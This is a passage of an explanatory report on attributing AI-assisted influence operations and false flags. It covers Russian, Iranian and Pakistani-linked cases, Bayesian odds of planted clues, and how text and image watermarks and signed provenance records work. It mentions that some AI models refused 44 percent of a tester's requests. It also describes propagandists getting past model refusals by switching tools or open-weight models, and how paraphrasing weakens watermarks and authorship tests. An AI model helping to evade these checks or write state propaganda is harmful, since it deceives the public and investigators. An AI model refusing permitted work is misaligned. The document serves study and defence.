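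Operators also use generative AI unevenly. In a network that Meta traced to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, a language model wrote unique articles for invented local news sites, but one group of accounts then posted identical messages within moments of each other.

**Profile photos** worked in a similar way. An investigator could search the web for a stolen picture and find its real owner, but an invented face has no original. Meta found that a network run by ANO Dialog, which targeted Armenia's 2026 election, produced videos of people who consistently resembled their AI-made profile photos. In Meta's experience, forensic analysis can still recognise most such videos as artificial. That shows the person does not exist, which helps in removing an account but does little to help find its operator.

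AI gives troll farms less reason to hire, and a smaller staff means fewer witnesses. Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, note that journalists, including one who joined the Internet Research Agency in 2015, learned how Russian troll farms worked by answering their job advertisements. Meta found that a commercial operation in Israel had connected its fake accounts directly to an AI service to write comments automatically.

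Even a firm with few writers has managers, clients and files that may expose it. A fake video news report claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. Debunking the video did not identify its makers. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, journalists later connected it to the Social Design Agency through documents leaked from an internal communications platform. They could have made the same connection whether people or software had produced the video.

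### Whether rewritten text still betrays its author

Most writers have habits of vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure, and a program can compare an anonymous text with samples from known people to find the closest match. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) describes earlier software meant to defeat such programs. Some of it swapped in synonyms, which often damaged the grammar, and some translated a text into another language and back, which could change its meaning. Language models avoid much of this damage. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites work by Alperin and colleagues, who found that tests of whether one person wrote two texts can become less reliable when language models paraphrase or imitate a style.

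An experiment with student writing shows how researchers measure what survives. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), the researchers rewrote posts and then let three matching programs loose on the results. Each program had other posts by every student and ranked all the students by how likely they were to have written the rewritten one. It scored 1 if the true author came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The researchers averaged these scores and divided by the average that random ranking would give:

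MRR ratio = mean reciprocal rank / mean reciprocal rank expected by chance

A ratio of 1 means the program did no better than chance. With 100 candidates, chance gives about 0.05, so a program that averaged 0.26 would have a ratio of about 5. Even so, it would usually fail to put the right person first.

The researchers' own method moved each text towards the average style of a group of similar writers. In two of the three collections, forum posts from Stanford's online courses and from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, writers faced a similar risk of identification under all but one of the rewriting methods.

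Such a program is harder to use on influence operations. It needs a list of suspects and samples of their writing, which investigators have only if, say, a troll farm's staff list leaks. It also looks for one person's habits, whereas "the Svetofor coalition" was a trace of a language that millions of people speak. The Burke operators asked ChatGPT to remove language traces like this one. OpenAI has not published a measure of how well ChatGPT did this, and the examples that gave the operators away came from text written without ChatGPT.

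Other programs, trained on samples from different AI models, try to identify which model wrote a text. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) examines one way to fool them, which is to rewrite one model's output so that the program attributes it to another chosen model. A forger might use this to make a text look Chinese or American, though even a correct label identifies only the model, not who used it.

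### Accounts, money and posting hours

Every influence network that Meta described in August 2026 used generative AI in some form. Meta found them all through behavioural signals, technical traces and the connections between accounts, and concludes that these methods still work. However, Meta could not have reported a network that successfully concealed those signals, so the safer conclusion is that using AI does not by itself protect an operator from detection.

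Operators hide their accounts and machines with methods that don't involve AI. An Iranian network aimed at African countries used proxy servers and "clean" devices unconnected to its other accounts. A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its invented people supposedly lived. Meta still attributed the first network to people in Iran and the second to Russian individuals, some of whom it had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency.

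Payments can be traced to someone, though often not to the sponsor. Freelancers ran a network in France and Spain that spent about $21,400 on advertising in support of Russian interests, and Meta believes Russians probably hired them to conceal the network's origin. A shared contractor can also link its clients. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign on Meta's platforms, had used the same contractor as a recent ANO Dialog network, which was one of the overlaps that connected the two.

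Investigators use posting hours to estimate where operators work, as Citizen Lab did with PRISONBREAK, but this evidence is becoming less dependable. Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026 and now post more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. Of the accounts its models flagged, 86 percent were correctly identified, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a change this large. An operator who can choose when an account goes quiet can also choose which time zone it appears to be in. This takes only scheduling software, so generative AI is at most part of the cause.

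If individual accounts look ordinary, investigators have to examine them as a group. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies such campaigns in a simulated social network. In each main test, 1,000 AI-run accounts, guided by an AI manager that never posted publicly, tried to change the views of 10,000 simulated users. The researchers ran each test 13 times with the campaign and 13 times without it. Relative to the runs without it, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and in a separate test it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. These shifts occurred among simulated users under rules the researchers chose.

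*IO Factory* argues that the evidence of a campaign run by AI agents lies in how accounts divide roles, how a story moves through them and how they adapt to feedback, though it did not test whether anyone could trace a campaign. Such a pattern could show that a thousand accounts belong to one campaign, but it might not identify the owner, because two owners using the same software might produce much the same pattern.

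### The AI company's records, and models that leave none

In 2023, Goldstein and Lohn suggested that social media platforms share the text posted by fake accounts they had removed, so that AI companies could search their logs for it. They noted that this method depends on how long companies keep logs. In the Burke case, the information went the other way, from the AI company to the platform. Brandt wants AI companies to publish regular reports on such findings, as social media companies already do.

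A log is only useful if somebody notices the account, and a propagandist's request can look quite ordinary. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 AI models to write posts supporting claims from media linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Their four kinds of prompt ranged from a plain request to one that gave the model the role of a news influencer, and none mentioned disinformation or where the claim came from. They counted a model as complying if its answer repeated the claim or made it worse.

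Compliance ranged from 9.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7 percent for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral. The test was in English only and measured how often the models complied, not whether anyone could trace their output. The results still matter for attribution because all three Ministral models, which complied at least 87 percent of the time, are open-weight and small enough to run on modest hardware. An operator whose requests are refused by a strict commercial model can therefore switch to one that complies more often and runs without any company's supervision.

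An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no account with an AI provider, and no provider that might notice its prompts. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, to plan the campaign, write the posts and direct the accounts. An operator that rented servers to do the same would leave a hosting account and a payment, which are the kinds of evidence investigators had before generative AI.

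The Burke operators would have been much safer with such a model. OpenAI would have had nothing to investigate, and Meta found its part of the network only after reviewing what OpenAI sent. That part had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram, so it might have gone unnoticed for a long time. Journalists could still have discovered the borrowed experts, the copied articles and "the Svetofor coalition", and learned from them that the institute was a sham and that somebody behind it probably wrote in a Slavic language. But they would not have had the Russian prompts.

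Goldstein and Lohn expected propagandists to move to open models for this reason. Three years later the Burke operators were still using ChatGPT, even though they needed VPNs to reach it. This does not refute the prediction, because AI companies can catch only the operators who did not move.

### Whether confident attribution becomes impossible

The strongest version of the worry comes from three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists "Confident attribution becomes impossible" as one of four ways deterrence could fail. An aggressor holds back only if it expects to be caught. Launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics make it very hard to hide who carried out a nuclear attack. But AI might help create weapons that are difficult to trace, such as sophisticated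 cyberattacks, or might produce disinformation that conceals an attacker. The paper presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened.

Losing one kind of clue does not have that effect. In the earlier invented example, a language slip raised the odds that people in the rival state ran the network from 4:1, or 80 percent, to 48:1, or 98 percent. Clean prose would have lowered them, because the analysts expected no slip 40 percent of the time from the rival's people and 95 percent of the time from a third party:

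posterior odds = 4 × (0.40 / 0.95) ≈ 1.7, or about 63 percent

If everyone polishes text with AI and slips become equally rare whoever is responsible, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analysts stay at 80 percent. They can no longer become nearly certain from language, but they also no longer take clean prose as a sign that the rival is innocent.

The AI company's records may then be stronger evidence than the slip. Suppose that if the rival's people are responsible, there is a 50 percent chance that some company finds prompts in the rival's language, because they use an open-weight model the other half of the time. Suppose the chance is 2 percent if a third party is responsible.

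prompts found: 4 × (0.50 / 0.02) = 100, or about 99 percent

no prompts found: 4 × (0.50 / 0.98) ≈ 2, or about 67 percent

With these figures, analysts learn more from careless operators' use of AI than they did from the old slip, but they are less sure who is responsible when the operators run their own model.

The strong claim is wrong for a campaign that runs for months, employs people and pays for services, because investigators can still examine its money, infrastructure and motive. Motive is the weakest evidence of the three, since asking who benefits can mislead. Money and infrastructure are much better evidence, as the contractor shared by Doppelganger and ANO Dialog shows, but operators can hide them behind freelancers and proxies. Goldstein and Lohn note that intelligence agencies can also hack into propagandists' computers and read their messages, an option that does not depend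 on which AI model the propagandists use.

The best evidence is moving out of public view. Anyone with the right language skills could check a grammatical mistake, and anyone could search for a copied sentence. An accusation based on prompts, logins or intercepted messages may be better founded but harder for the accused state, or a neutral one, to verify.

The strong claim is most plausible for a single forgery. Somebody who makes one clip with an open-weight model and posts it once from a new account hires no staff, buys no advertising and leaves no pattern of working hours. Public research covers such cases less. Two Six Technologies, for example, left out accounts created to spread only one story, and the networks that Meta removes are by definition groups. Investigators also have little time. OpenAI published its findings on the Burke Institute about eighteen months after the institute's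 website appeared, even though the operators had left their requests on OpenAI's own servers.

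## How a false flag works and how it is exposed

An operator who knows how investigators reason can plant clues that point to someone else. The people behind the Burke Institute mostly tried to remove traces of themselves. A false flag operator also has to add traces, and each one gives investigators something more to check.

A false flag needs a culprit whom the audience is already inclined to suspect, and clues that point to that culprit. The right people then have to notice the clues. Any voter can read the signature on a threatening email, but a trace buried in a computer program works only if a specialist looks for it. Finally, the story has to hold up when investigators compare the clues with evidence the forger could not arrange, such as logins, payments and intercepted messages. The known cases failed this last test. A false flag that passed it would look like an ordinary attribution,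 so nobody knows how many have passed.

### The emails signed by the Proud Boys

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, news broke that registered Democrats in several states had received threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. The emails told them to switch to the Republican Party and vote for Donald Trump or "we will come after you". The Proud Boys were a believable culprit because they supported Trump, who had been criticized three weeks earlier for failing to condemn them in a televised debate. The group denied sending the emails, and US officials blamed Iran the next day.

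Little besides the signature and a forged sender address linked the emails to the Proud Boys. Cable and Thiel found in *Analysis of Wednesday’s foreign election interference announcement* (2020) that the emails had apparently passed through two hijacked servers, belonging to an Estonian textbook publisher and a Saudi insurance company. This supported the group's denial but did not show who had sent the emails.

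Some of the emails linked to a video in which a supposed Proud Boys hacker broke into voter records and filled in fraudulent absentee ballots. Cable and Thiel concluded that the makers had very likely staged it. The server shown being hacked was in Moldova and had no website, and its database had a table for each state, which no real election office would have. The makers had tried to hide identifying details but missed an IP address visible 28 seconds into the video.

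In *'Dumb mistake' exposed Iranian hand behind fake Proud Boys US election emails*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard, officials said that this address led back to earlier Iranian hacking and that analysts had checked it against intercepted communications. The hosting company said the server had been in service only since 6 October. An address with such a short history seems like weak evidence by itself, so the intercepts may have mattered more.

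The Iranian clue could also have been planted. "Either they made a dumb mistake or wanted to get caught," one US official told Reuters, adding that other evidence had ruled out a false flag. The public could not see that evidence. Cable and Thiel, who had the emails and the video, wrote that they could not independently attribute the operation to Iran, and Iran denied it.

In November 2021 American prosecutors charged two Iranian contractors, whose company had worked for Iran's government. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Two Iranian Nationals*, the group had downloaded more than 100,000 voters' records from one state's misconfigured system. No court has tested these allegations, and the prosecutors did not say in the announcement who had ordered the emails.

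The charges also cast doubt on the claim by John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, that the aim was to hurt Trump, which The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US intelligence alleges Iran sent fake emails to threaten voters*. Prosecutors say that the same people, again posing as Proud Boys, wrote to Republican politicians and Trump's campaign claiming that Democrats planned to tamper with mail-in ballots. Someone who only wanted Trump to lose probably wouldn't have sent his side that message. The prosecutors' explanation, that the group wanted to sow discord and undermine confidence in the election, fits both sets of messages better.

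### The planted record in Olympic Destroyer

The best-documented planted clue comes from a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February, a destructive program later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony. The Olympic website reportedly went down, so ticket holders could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their Wi-Fi. The attackers had planted clues for security researchers, who were much more expert than the American voters who received the Proud Boys emails.

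Talos, the security research arm of the American company Cisco, found traces of several hacking groups. One routine for wiping files resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. About 18.5 percent of the code matched a tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool was based on a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Another function had previously appeared only in the work of a second Chinese group. Talos declined to name a culprit and suspected that the author had planted some of the evidence.

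The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a hidden record of those tools, known as the Rich header. Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow, found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from a branch of Lazarus. Normally that would mean the same people had built both programs on the same set-up. But the header listed Visual Studio 6, which dates from the 1990s, while the program referred to a file that did not exist then and contained start-up code from the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the header from the North Korean program.

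Kaspersky also found another copy of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack, with a header that looked genuine. The attackers seem to have been in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake one.

Kaspersky had noticed the matching headers by 13 February, four days after the attack, but held back because the match seemed "too good to be true". The attackers had otherwise made almost no mistakes. They had used a VPN and a hosting company that a Russian-speaking group had used before, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*. Both services sell to the public, so this was weak evidence, and Kaspersky still considered the authorship an open question.

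In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors accuse two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). The indictment alleges that the hackers wrote the code to look like the work of Lazarus, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Britain's cyber security agency attributed the attacks to the GRU with high confidence, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

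Researchers therefore exposed the fake within weeks, but 32 months passed before the United States charged anyone. The attackers had tried to blame North Korea, a nuclear-armed state, for an attack on South Korea, with which it has never signed a peace treaty. If South Korea had retaliated on the basis of the forged header, it would have targeted the wrong country.

### The Omani princess and her old account name

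In April 2020 a Twitter account in the name of Princess Mona bint Fahd of Oman warned that a million workers might be expelled from Oman if India did not stop persecuting Muslims. The tweet tagged Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and drew more than 5,000 retweets within hours, according to International Business Times India (2020). The profile listed the princess's real university position. ThePrint (2020), an Indian news site, judged that an ordinary user could not have known for certain that the account was fake.

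The princess disowned the tweet on 22 April, India's ambassador publicly thanked her, and Twitter suspended the account the next day. Alt News (2020) found that the account had earlier used the name @pak_fauj, which means "Pakistan army" in Urdu, and had posted about military matters. Another account posed as a Dubai businesswoman, and newspapers including the South China Morning Post and Gulf News quoted her as a real person. A cached copy of an old post showed that the account's owner had earlier claimed to be a Pakistani living in Malaysia. Twitter lets users change their account names and keep their followers, so an old account can quickly take on a new identity, but other users may remember the old one.

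This method has also been used outside South Asia. *Royal Sockpuppets and Handle Switching* describes a network linked to Saudi Arabia that posed as dissident members of Qatar's royal family and spread rumours of a coup there.

The Omani tweet came at a bad time for India. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, contacted his counterparts in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Oman, and Indian diplomats were exposing fake accounts, according to The Times Kuwait. But real people had started the quarrel. Indians working in the Gulf had blamed Muslims for spreading Covid-19, and an old tweet in which an Indian member of parliament insulted Arab women had resurfaced. A real princess, Hend Al Qassimi of Sharjah, had criticised the hate speech, and so had Kuwait's government.

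The Week's *Widening gulf* (2020) calls the fake tweet "equally damaging", comparing it with the member of parliament's remarks. The tweet may have done as much damage for a day or two, but its threat was believable only because real Gulf figures were already angry.

The old account names suggest that the users were Pakistani, but not that Pakistan's government was involved. A private supporter of the army might well have called an account @pak_fauj. An anonymous Indian official quoted by India Writes saw "clear imprints" of Pakistan's ISI in the campaign but offered no evidence that others could check.

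### Coffins at the Eiffel Tower

In 2024 people left coffins by the Eiffel Tower and painted coffin-themed graffiti in Paris, as a warning to France not to send soldiers to Ukraine. A supposed Ukrainian art collective called Mriya ("Dream") claimed responsibility on Facebook. Meta found that the collective did not exist and that the claim came from a network of 43 Facebook accounts and 85 Pages, run from Russia, that pretended to support Ukraine while trying to undermine it. Another invented group, the Ukrainian European Front, claimed some of the other stunts, which included stickers in France and Germany that purported to show dead Ukrainian soldiers.

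The network demanded Western weapons, which real supporters of Ukraine wanted too, but it also dwelt on Ukrainian casualties and called for harsher punishment of draft evaders and for a presidential election during the war. Meta based its attribution on links to people in Russia, some of whom were connected to the Internet Research Agency and the Social Design Agency.

Meta could not confirm that the people who posted about the stunts had also staged them, although some flyers had codes that led to the operation's Telegram accounts. In August 2026, Meta noted overlaps with a newer Russian network and called the stunts false flags.

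Exposure does not always defeat an influence operation. Meta observed in 2024 that Russia's hired operators tended to be noisy at the start, as if they wanted researchers and journalists to notice them. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency, had used reports of its failures to make his operations seem to be everywhere. However, a false flag fails in its aim of getting somebody else blamed if investigators expose it at once.

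### What a planted clue does to the odds

Investigators can include the possibility of planted evidence in their calculations. In the invented example, the analysts put the probability of a language slip at 0.6 if the rival's people were responsible and 0.05 if a third party was. The resulting likelihood ratio of 12 raised their confidence that the rival was responsible from 80 to 98 percent.

Let q be the probability that a third party, if it is responsible for the operation, tries to plant the slip. Suppose that the slip appears in the material half the time when the third party tries to plant it, and 5 percent of the time when the third party does not.

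probability of the slip if a third party is responsible = 0.5q + 0.05(1 − q)

likelihood ratio = 0.6 / [0.5q + 0.05(1 − q)]

With q = 0.1, the probability of the slip is 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095, and the ratio falls to 0.6 / 0.095, or about 6.3. The table also shows the results for a neutral government that starts with odds of only 1:4, a 20 percent probability, that the rival is responsible.

| q | Likelihood ratio | Analysts who start at 80% | Neutral government that starts at 20% |
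|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 96% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 84% | 25% |

A one-in-ten chance of planting nearly halves the value of the slip as evidence, but the analysts' estimate barely changes because they already suspected the rival. If planting is almost certain, the slip raises their confidence only from 80 to 84 percent.

When nobody can plant the slip, both governments think the rival is probably responsible. At q = 0.9 they disagree completely, although they have the same evidence and weigh it the same way. When clues can be forged, attribution relies on the prior, and enemies already suspect each other. That suspicion may be correct, since hostile states do run campaigns against each other. But a government that relies on its prior will struggle to persuade anyone who does not share it.

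A clue can also be suspiciously good. Suppose that q is 0.9 and that the slip is always present when forgers plant it. The probability of seeing the slip is then about 0.9 if a third party is responsible and 0.6 if the rival's people are. The ratio drops to about 0.66, so finding the slip lowers the analysts' probability that the rival is responsible from 80 to about 73 percent. Kaspersky was uneasy about the matching headers for similar reasons.

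To recover the lost certainty, analysts need evidence that is harder to plant. At q = 0.9, an independent clue with a ratio of about 9, perhaps a payment or an intercepted message, would restore their confidence to 98 percent.

### What AI makes cheap and what it does not

The value of q depends partly on how hard a clue is to plant, and generative AI has made some clues much easier to plant. A forger used to need someone who spoke a rival's dialect to imitate it convincingly. A language model can now supply the regional phrases and typical mistakes. Voice cloning can likewise imitate an official's speech. A forger might also copy the hidden watermark of another country's AI service.

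Forged documents are another example. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Other users have drafted forged materials with ChatGPT and switched to other tools when it refused to help, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

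The Latin American campaign still depended on people. Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. The centre recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and seem to have written much of what it published. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories placed in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Placing a story in such an outlet requires contacts, or at least a front that an editor will take seriously.

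AI gives a forger little help in faking infrastructure, payment trails or long account histories. To frame a rival through its infrastructure, the forger would need to log in from the right networks over a long period or break into the rival's own servers. To frame it through payments, the forger would need to move real money through accounts that lead back to the rival.

Platforms date each post themselves, so forgers cannot backdate posts to make a new account look old, but they can buy old accounts. Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they had aged. Most were dormant, and Meta described them as part of the supply chain for fraud. If such accounts appeared in a campaign against India, their Pakistani origin would show where they were made, but not necessarily who was using them.

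The clues that AI makes easy to fake are mostly ones the public can judge for itself, such as a voice, a turn of phrase or a leaked memo. Journalists and politicians can react to these within minutes, but the evidence that would contradict them usually takes longer to find.

### Crying "false flag"

A government accused of an operation can weaken the evidence against it without proving that somebody framed it. If it persuades its audience that planted clues are common, even genuine clues lose value. Cisco Talos warned that a guilty state could even cite a security company's honest mistake in its defense. A false-flag accusation is therefore useful propaganda whether or not it is true. When Facebook shut down the Ukrainian European Front's Page, the Russian operators created a new one and blamed "Putin's trolls" for the removal. In South Asia, such accusations are also a routine response to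 violence, as they were after the Pahalgam attack in April 2025.

People trying to expose foreign propaganda can also mislead the public. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024) describes an Australian example. On 19 August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted similar, apparently AI-written messages in support of Linda Reynolds, a former defence minister who was suing a former member of her staff for defamation. Hardly anyone saw them until other users shared screenshots and speculated that Reynolds had paid for the bots. News reports then suggested that a foreign actor was responsible, and some said it was probably a foreign state. Reynolds had to deny any knowledge of the accounts, and her lawyer told the court that foreign states might be targeting her.

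Thomas found no evidence for either theory. The accounts also posted about Canadian and American politics, took both sides, and followed many cryptocurrency promoters. Thomas thinks their owners probably planned to sell them as fake followers and that the software had picked up Reynolds's name from the news. This explanation is also an inference from the accounts' behaviour. Whether or not it is right, journalists and lawyers blamed foreign states without evidence, and a national audience and a court heard the claim. Thomas expects AI to make such mistakes more common, because AI makes operations harder to attribute and uncertain people tend to fall back on what they already believe.

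The Gulf dispute shows how this can happen between rivals. Anil Wadhwa, a fellow at an Indian think tank, told The Week that the whole social media campaign was a well-orchestrated move by Pakistan. Some of the accounts were fake and probably Pakistani, but the complaints from Hend Al Qassimi and the Kuwaiti government were genuine. Blaming Pakistan for the whole campaign gave Indians a reason to ignore those complaints. An unproven accusation can also enter the record analysts use to set their prior odds and make the next accusation easier to believe.

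Caution can also do harm. If US officials had waited months to name Iran in 2020, Democrats would have gone to the polls still wondering whether the Proud Boys had their addresses. The officials had an IP address and intercepted messages, whereas the Australian commentators had only a suspicion.

### Third parties that would gain from a war

The odds calculation treats everyone outside the rival state as a single "third party", but some outsiders have a much stronger motive than others. A militant group may gain more from a provocation between India and Pakistan than either government would. Groups that fight Pakistan's army near the Afghan border would face fewer soldiers if the army moved troops east to meet India. If investigators were right about the 2008 hoax call, an imprisoned militant with a smuggled phone nearly caused such a move. Groups that fight India in Kashmir might gain recruits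 from a war and would see any peace talks collapse.

A militant group can also take the risk more easily than a government because it has no capital city or air bases to lose if somebody discovers the forgery. It does not need the deception to last, since a false message believed for one night could be enough if aircraft take off before morning.

Militants may not try this often, because many groups want credit for what they do and a false flag works only if they stay silent. In its latest reporting period, Meta removed about 2,000 accounts and other items belonging to militant networks in Pakistan. It says such organisations aim to spread propaganda, recruit, raise money, intimidate opponents and call for violence, but it does not list impersonating a government. There is therefore better evidence that militants have a motive for false flags than that they carry them out. AI does make imitation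 easier, since a group no longer needs a gifted mimic to pose as a minister or a general.

Motive matters because q differs so much between suspects. A spammer who sells fake followers has no reason to frame anyone, so q is close to 0 and a language slip is strong evidence against the rival. A group that wants a war would run the operation to frame the rival, so q is close to 1 and the same slip is almost no evidence. Analysts should be most doubtful of an obvious clue in the days after a militant attack, when the people most likely to plant one are clearly active and both governments are most inclined to believe it.

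## What watermarks and provenance records can and cannot prove

A language slip is easy to plant, so companies and governments have turned to marks that depend on secret keys, such as watermarks and provenance records. Some generators hide watermarks in their output. Provenance records are signed data attached to a file that describe how it was made and edited. Both can help answer two of the questions about the invented clip of the Indian general, namely whether it is synthetic and which tool produced it. In a crisis between rivals, however, someone has a reason to tamper with them.

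### A watermark in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) shows how to bias that draw so that a program can measure the effect but readers don't notice it.

1. The software combines the last token or last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
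2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list. A different preceding token produces a different split.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. The model draws its next token as usual, and the process starts again.

With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies the odds of choosing a green token over a red one by e², or about 7.4. If many words would fit equally well, a green list with 25 percent of the vocabulary then supplies about 71 percent of the choices. If only one word fits, as when "Obama" follows "Barack", the watermark has almost no effect on the choice.

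Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists for a finished text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A writer who does not know the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical variation in G due to chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a z above 4 as a detection. Unmarked text should score that high about three times in 100,000.

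In a 200-word passage with one token per word and γ = 0.25, we would expect 50 green words by chance, give or take about 6.

110 green words: z = (110 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 9.8

after a paraphrase, 65 green words: z = (65 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 2.4

The first result leaves no real doubt that the passage is watermarked. About one in 140 unmarked passages would reach the second, so it is some evidence if investigators already suspect the passage. A platform could not use the second result as a threshold, because it would wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million human texts.

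Watermarks are harder to detect in short posts. A 25-word comment needs 15 green words to pass z = 4. If the model uses green words at the same rate as in the long passage, the comment will have about 14 and will usually escape detection. The formula also understates false positives at this length. The exact probability that 25 unmarked words include at least 15 green ones is about two in 10,000, seven times the rate the formula gives.

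Investigators who have already grouped accounts by their behaviour can get around this by testing the posts together. Forty marked comments of 25 words make 1,000 words, and 550 green words among them would give a z of about 22. The test must count repeated phrases only once, because otherwise a phrase copied across forty accounts would have its chance green words counted forty times. A watermark is therefore more useful against a network than against one forged message.

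In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the test detected the watermark in 99.4 percent of about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens each. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text, such as memorised passages and sports results in a fixed format.

### SynthID and the marks now in use

The best-known commercial watermarks belong to SynthID, a family developed by Google DeepMind. When several words would fit, its text version chooses among them using a key and the preceding words in place of the ordinary random draw, without pushing the model towards a fixed list of words. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier noted in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (2024) that it works on texts as short as 200 tokens.

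Anthropic's Claude uses a version of the same method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark contains nothing about the user, and the key can only help estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. The key cannot show whether a person or another company's model wrote an unmarked text. Claude also marks its translations, because it chooses every word in them. If a Pakistani newspaper used Claude to translate an Indian minister's speech, the English text could test positive for Claude's watermark even though the minister really gave the speech.

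OpenAI began introducing its own text watermark, textGrain, in the European Union on 5 October 2026, according to a guide from the software company Vappingo.

SynthID's image version uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to the pixels of a finished picture and a second to look for it. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a variant offered to partner companies. They used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, such as colour changes, added noise and compression. With the detector set so that about 0.1 percent of unmarked images would trigger it, it found 99.98 percent of the marked images after edits of random strength and 99.72 percent after the harshest edits.

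By May 2026 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images that month and for audio in July. Anyone can check an image, video or recording for Google's watermark in the Gemini app, and OpenAI has a public checker for its own images and audio.

Text detectors are less open. Gemini's public check does not accept pasted text, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits Claude's detector to approved organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. There is good reason to restrict access, because a forger who could query a detector freely could keep adjusting a text until the result changed. But a government accused based on a text watermark has to trust the company that holds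 the key.

Outsiders have little chance of checking for themselves whether a model is watermarked. In September 2026, Desyatirikov sent Claude carefully designed prompts and analysed the answers for signs of a watermark (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). The published test he started from detected the watermark in a small model he had marked himself, but found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

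A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often in some test conditions than in others, so the result was inconclusive by the tester's own rules. Anthropic later marked the other two models, and one of them then showed a pattern of the same size, which suggests that the pattern in Fable was the watermark. A specialist needed this much work to find a mark that the company openly admits to, so a foreign ministry will not manage it during a crisis.

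### Signed records

Provenance records work differently from watermarks. Their main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology companies, camera makers and news organisations. The records are called Content Credentials.

When a camera or program saves a file with a provenance record, it computes a hash, a short string of digits derived from the content. It then uses a private key to sign the hash together with a statement of how it made the file. The statement may give the camera model, the editing software or the AI system, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. A certificate ties the key to a company. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hash, which won't match the signed one if even a single pixel has changed.

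A forger without the key cannot produce a valid provenance record for an altered file, but removing a record takes no skill. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary actions that can destroy a record. OpenAI and Google therefore combine records with watermarks, which are more likely to survive a screenshot but hold far less detail.

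A valid provenance record shows that somebody with access to the signing key or device signed this exact file, but not that the scene was real. A camera that signs its photos would also sign a photo of a deepfake displayed on a high-quality screen, or a genuine photo of a staged attack.

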